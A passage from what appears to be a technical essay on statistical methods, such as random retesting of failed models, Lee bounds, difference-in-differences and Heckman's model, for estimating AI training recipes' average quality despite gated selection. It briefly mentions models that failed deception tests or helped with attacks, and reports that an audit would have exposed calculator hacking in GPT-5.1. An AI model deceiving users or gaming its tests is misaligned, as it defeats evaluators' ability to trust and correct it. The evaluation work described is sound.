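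### Retesting a random share of the failures

To estimate the recipe's average from fresh scores, a developer also needs fresh scores from some of the failed models, but a random sample of them is enough. The developer weights each retested failure by 1 divided by its chance of being picked. If the developer retests a quarter of the failures, each retested model counts four times, once for itself and three times for failures that were not retested.

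In the running example, the 24.4% of runs that pass average 76.4 on a fresh test, and the 75.6% that fail average 67.9. Put together in the right proportions, they give the recipe's mean:

0.244 × 76.4 + 0.756 × 67.9 = 70.0

The idea comes from survey research. Smith (2006), in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, traces it to Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz (1946), who proposed following up a sample of the people who hadn't responded. It can work very well when the researchers are persistent. *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness* (2020) evaluates a job-readiness programme by returning to its participants after 18 months. The researchers took a random half of the participants they had failed to reach and spent heavily on tracking them, even to other countries. One had died, but they found the other 60 and gave each a weight of 2.

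*Double sampling for informatively missing data* (Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method's assumptions, using the example of patients who leave their health plan before doctors can record how their weight changed after surgery. Among missing patients with the same recorded characteristics, those the researchers manage to measure must not differ systematically from the others. Every missing patient must also have some chance of selection. A telephone survey can break the first assumption, because people decide whether to answer, and those who have regained weight may prefer not to.

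The first assumption is easier to meet with stored models than with patients, who can refuse follow-up. The main threat is that staff will override the draw, perhaps by keeping a failed model that looks interesting. They can use such a model however they like, but it shouldn't replace one that the draw selected.

The chance of selection can differ between failures, but it can't be zero for any of them. A developer could retest half of its near misses (regression discontinuity also needs these retests) and a tenth of its other failures, with weights of 2 and 10. If it always deletes the most alarming models without retesting them, the estimate describes the recipe without its most alarming results.

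Retesting fewer models makes the estimate less precise. If the running example had 100 runs, retesting all of them would give the recipe's average a standard error of 0.7 points. Retesting only a quarter of the failures raises this to 1.2, and retesting a tenth raises it to 1.8. When comparing two recipes with 100 runs each, a developer that retests every model has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.9 points. A developer that retests a quarter of the failures has the same chance only if the difference is 4.8 points.

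Runs that the developer stopped early are harder to include because they have no final score. Letting a random few finish is the equivalent of a retest. Suppose staff stop 60 of 100 runs halfway through. Allowing six of the 60 to continue would add about 4% to the total computing time, which seems worthwhile to find out whether the early warnings were right.

### Bounds when the failures are gone

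A developer that has deleted its failed models without retesting any can no longer calculate the recipe's average from fresh scores, but it may still be able to work out a range for the difference between two recipes. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2009) introduced the usual method, which trims scores the same way as the bounds for manipulated or missing scores at a pass mark.

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains 100 models with recipe A and 100 with recipe B, then runs the same evaluation on all of them. 80 of the A models and 60 of the B models pass. On a new test, A's survivors average 82 and B's average 80. The 2-point difference could be misleading, because 20 of A's survivors may have no counterpart among B's.

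Suppose that every run that passes with B would also have passed with A. A's 80 survivors then consist of 60 runs that would have passed with either recipe and 20 that passed only because of A. The share to trim is:

(0.80 − 0.60) ÷ 0.80 = 25%

If the 20 extra runs are the weakest of the 80, the other 60 average 84, and recipe A raises scores by 4 points. If they are the strongest 20, the other 60 average 79.5, and recipe A lowers scores by half a point. Apart from sampling error, the effect on runs that would pass with either recipe must be between −0.5 and +4 points, because no group of 60 can average more than the highest-scoring 60 or less than the lowest-scoring 60.

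Lee developed this method to study the Job Corps, an American programme that gives disadvantaged young people about eight months of residential training. The government had chosen at random who could enrol. But researchers could observe wages only for people with jobs, and the programme affected who had one. Four years later, about 61% of those offered a place were working, compared with 57% of the others. Trimming 6.8% of the wages in the first group put the effect on wages between roughly −2% and +9%.

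Filling in the missing wages with the highest and lowest plausible values requires no assumption about who works, and it gave a range from about −75% to +80%. In the invented example, this is the only approach available for the average over all 100 runs of each recipe. If scores can range from 0 to 100, recipe A's average is between 65.6 and 85.6 and recipe B's is between 48 and 88, so recipe A could be anywhere from 22 points worse to 38 points better.

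The trimmed range is narrowest when the two pass rates are close. If they are equal and the assumption holds, the same runs pass with both recipes, and the simple difference between the survivors is correct. Trimming separately within groups defined before training, such as models of the same size, can also narrow the range and never widens it.

### Whose effect is it?

Lee's assumption, called monotonicity, is that switching from B to A can turn a failure into a pass but never a pass into a failure. The two pass rates can't confirm it, because even if the switch turned 30 of 100 runs from failures into passes and 10 from passes into failures, the rates would still be 80% for A and 60% for B.

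Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, proposed the framework that defines the group the result applies to. The framework is for comparisons that depend on something that happens after treatment, and it sorts units by what would happen to them under each treatment, including the one they didn't get. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, applies the framework to a drug's effect on quality of life when some patients die before anyone can measure it. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* calls the four resulting groups always-survivors, protected, harmed and never-survivors.

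With recipe A as the treatment, monotonicity implies that the 100 runs contain 60 that always survive, 20 that A protects, none that it harms, and 20 that never survive. Lee's range is for the effect on the 60 that always survive. The method can't estimate the effect on the other groups because the protected runs have no fresh scores with recipe B and the runs that never survive have none with either recipe.

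Some statisticians dislike effects of this kind. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that they concern an unknown part of the population, which may be small or even empty, and rest on assumptions that no real experiment could disprove. The objection is especially strong for training runs, because a seed that happens to work well with one recipe may not help with another, whereas a frail patient is frail with either drug. If luck didn't carry over between recipes at all, 48 of the 100 runs would pass with both (80% of 60), 32 only with A and 12 only with B, so monotonicity would be false.

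Monotonicity is more believable when A and B are alternative ways of finishing the same 100 base models, since a weak base model would probably struggle with both. Without monotonicity, the developer can still calculate a range in this example because the pass rates add up to more than 100%, which means at least 40 runs must pass with both recipes. The developer then has to trim both groups of survivors to 40. If A's best 40 average 86 and its lowest 40 average 78, while B's average 82.5 and 77.5, the effect is between −4.5 and +8.5. This range is nearly three times as wide as the original and rules out very little.

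### When a developer changes the pass mark

If one team raises its pass mark while another leaves its own unchanged, a method called difference-in-differences can estimate how much of the rise in the first team's published scores comes from stricter selection. It subtracts the change in the second team's scores from the change in the first team's.

Suppose two teams start with the recipe from the running example and a pass mark of 75. Over the next year, both recipes improve by 1 point, and the first team raises its pass mark to 80. Both teams report fresh scores.

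| | Survivors' average before | Survivors' average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that raised its mark | 76.4 | 79.6 | +3.2 |
| Team that kept its mark | 76.4 | 76.9 | +0.5 |
| Difference | | | 2.7 |

The estimate that the stricter mark accounts for 2.7 points of the first team's gain is correct. The remaining half point understates the recipe's improvement of 1 point, because a fixed mark hides some of the progress. Difference-in-differences on survivors therefore measures the effect of the gate, and the developer still needs the failed models to measure the effect of the recipe.

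The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two averages would have moved by the same amount if neither mark had changed. This is doubtful if the first team raised its mark because its new recipe was doing well. Scores from several earlier years would help test the assumption, since teams that were improving at different speeds before the change would probably have kept doing so.

Researchers more often use difference-in-differences to evaluate a new training method, and then a change in the pass mark is a nuisance. When different units are sampled before and after, the usual versions of the method assume that both samples come from the same population. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) describes how this assumption can fail in a study of how the file-sharing service Napster affected music sales. Early internet users were younger,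 richer and more technically skilled than those who came later. Average spending on music among internet users may therefore have fallen partly because the newcomers had never been willing to pay much for it.

Sant'Anna and Xu's method allows the mix of units to change, as long as trends are parallel among units with the same recorded characteristics. They also propose a test that compares its result with one from a method that assumes the mix stays the same. A large gap suggests that this assumption is wrong. Their method is less precise than the one that assumes no change, and it can't adjust for unrecorded characteristics. For example, two models of the same size, trained on the same data, may differ in quality because one had to score 75 to pass and the other had to score 80.

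Following the same runs over time doesn't solve the problem if some are dropped before the end. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the runs improve by 6 points between two checkpoints and half by 2 points. One group gets closer monitoring, which has no effect on scores but leads staff to keep the slow runs. In the other group, staff drop them. The remaining runs improve by 4 points on average in the monitored group and by 6 in the other, so monitoring appears to reduce improvement by 2 points.

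*Difference-in-Differences with Sample Selection* (Rathnayake, Negi and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by combining difference-in-differences with Lee's trimming. This approach needs parallel trends only among the units that would stay in the data with or without the treatment. Half of the monitored runs are such units. If they are the half that improved least, they improved by 2 points, and if they are the half that improved most, by 6. Subtracting the comparison group's 6-point improvement gives an effect between −4 and 0, a range that includes the true effect.

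To know how much to trim, the researchers must also assume that the monitored runs would have dropped out at the same rate as the others if nobody had monitored them. Rathnayake and colleagues discuss a company that lets some employees work from home. The equivalent assumption there is plausible if eligibility is unrelated to who was likely to resign, but much less so if managers offer home working to people they expect to burn out. The same problem would arise if staff monitored their most troubled runs more closely.

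### Heckman's selection model

*Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) offers a single estimate instead of a range. It treats the bias among survivors as a missing variable in a regression, which researchers can add if they can calculate it.

For normally distributed scores, the missing variable is λ from the earlier formulas for the survivors' averages. Economists call it the inverse Mills ratio. Among runs of the same recipe, the survivors' average fresh score is:

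E[*Y* | pass] = recipe's mean + *b* × λ

The number *b* depends on how closely quality and passing are related. The researcher first uses every run, including the failures, to fit a model that predicts each run's chance of passing from characteristics such as its size and its pass mark. Each predicted chance gives a value of λ. The researcher then estimates *b* by regressing the survivors' fresh scores on λ and the characteristics that affect quality.

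Suppose the developer in the running example randomly assigns half of its runs a mark of 75 and the other half a mark of 80. The pass rates are 24% and 8%, which correspond to λ values of 1.29 and 1.84. The survivors average 76.4 and 79.2 on a fresh test. A line through these two points has a slope of about 5, and extending it back to λ = 0, where every run would pass, gives the recipe's mean:

76.4 − 5 × 1.29 ≈ 70

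The developer has recovered the average of all its runs without any scores from the failed ones. It needed only the number of failures at each mark, so this method is attractive for old records.

Heckman's method relies on a strong assumption about runs that nobody can see, which is that the failures form the lower part of a single bell curve. Suppose that one run in ten collapses during training and would score about 30, while the rest are as before. The recipe's true mean is now 66. The collapsed runs never pass, so the survivors' averages don't change, and the pass rates fall only to 22% and 7%. Heckman's method would put the mean at 69.5, because a separate cluster of collapsed runs doesn't fit its assumption. Retesting a random share of the failures would give the right answer on average, although with few retests it might miss the collapsed runs altogether.

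The random pass mark in this example is what economists call an excluded variable, because it affects whether a run passes but not its quality. The model can work without one, but the results are often poor. *Copula based generalized additive models with non-random sample selection* (2015) explains that λ usually follows almost a straight line over most of its range. If size is the only characteristic that predicts passing, λ is nearly a straight-line function of size, and the regression can't separate the effect of size on quality from the effect of selection. *Using Instruments for Selection to Adjust for Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization* (2022) gives the same reason for including a variable that affects only selection.

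Good excluded variables are hard to find. Lee had a lot of data on the Job Corps applicants, but everything that predicted whether they had a job, such as education or a criminal record, could also affect their wages. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) proposes models that don't need one and that relax some of Heckman's other assumptions, though they still have to assume some structure to make up for the missing scores.

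For Heckman's model, an AI developer might use differences in strictness between rotating reviewers, or small differences in difficulty between versions of a test. A release deadline would be a worse choice because it could rush training as well as review. A developer willing to randomise its pass mark could just as easily retest a random share of its failed models, which requires far weaker assumptions. Heckman's model is therefore most useful when the failed models are no longer available and the standard for passing happened to vary for reasons unrelated to quality.

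| Method | Data needed | What it estimates | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split test | Two separate sets of questions for each survivor | Survivors' average true score | Staff choose models using both sets, or training targets both |
| Random retention | The outcome of every run, and fresh scores for survivors and a random share of failures | The recipe's average | Staff override the draw, or some failures can't take the test |
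| Lee bounds | Both recipes' pass rates and their survivors' fresh scores | A range for the effect on runs that pass with either recipe | Some runs pass only with the recipe that has the lower pass rate |
| Difference-in-differences | Survivors' fresh scores before and after, from a team that changed its mark and one that didn't | The effect of the new mark on the survivors' average | The two teams would have progressed differently anyway |
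| Heckman's model | Characteristics of every run, survivors' fresh scores, and a variable that affects only passing | The recipe's average | The variable also affects quality, or scores don't follow a bell curve |

### The minimum record

A developer that wants to keep all these options open, along with regression discontinuity, needs five pieces of information about its runs:

- An entry for every run, made when training starts, with the recipe and the main settings. Staff who add runs to the list only when they finish can forget the ones that went badly.
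- The first gate score, with the pass mark that applied at the time.
- Every later retest, in order, including those that the model failed.
- The reason for dropping the run. A model that failed a deception test and one that fell victim to a budget cut are both missing, but only the first is missing because of its behaviour.
- A fresh score for every survivor and for a random share of the failures, with the chance that each failure had of being picked.

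Scores are easy to store. At a kilobyte per run, the record of 950 runs would take up less space than a photograph. The weights, which are the model's parameters, need much more. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters takes up 2 gigabytes, so 950 of them would fit on one ordinary hard disk. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes. A company that can afford to train such a model can afford to store it, but it also has to protect every stored copy.

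A company may have reason to keep the full record secret, but most of the record's value doesn't depend on publishing it. The company can use the record to judge its own recipes and publish only the pass rate and the estimated average for all runs. Readers would have to trust those two numbers unless an outside assessor had confirmed that the record was complete.

The strongest objection to random retention is that it means keeping some dangerous models. A model that failed because it deceived its users or helped with an attack could do harm if someone stole it, or if an employee later used it without knowing its history. But the developer doesn't have to keep the weights for long. It can make the random draw on the day a model fails, run the fresh test in the same secure environment as the gate, and then delete the weights and keep the score. The developer then can't run tests devised later,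 but that is a much smaller loss than having no score at all.

The developer could reduce that loss by saving the model's answers. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated replies would have exposed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release. If a developer discovers a new fault next year, it can search for it in the saved answers of models that failed this year. Some answers may be dangerous, such as working instructions for an attack, and the developer would need to delete those or protect them as it does the weights.

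A few models may be too risky even to test. For these, the developer should record the run and the reason and leave the fresh score blank. If 2 runs in 100 have blank scores on a test scored from 0 to 100, the recipe's average can vary by at most 2 points depending on the missing scores, and the developer can report that range. If 30 runs have blank scores, the range is too wide to be useful for judging average quality, but the number of untestable models then matters more than the average.
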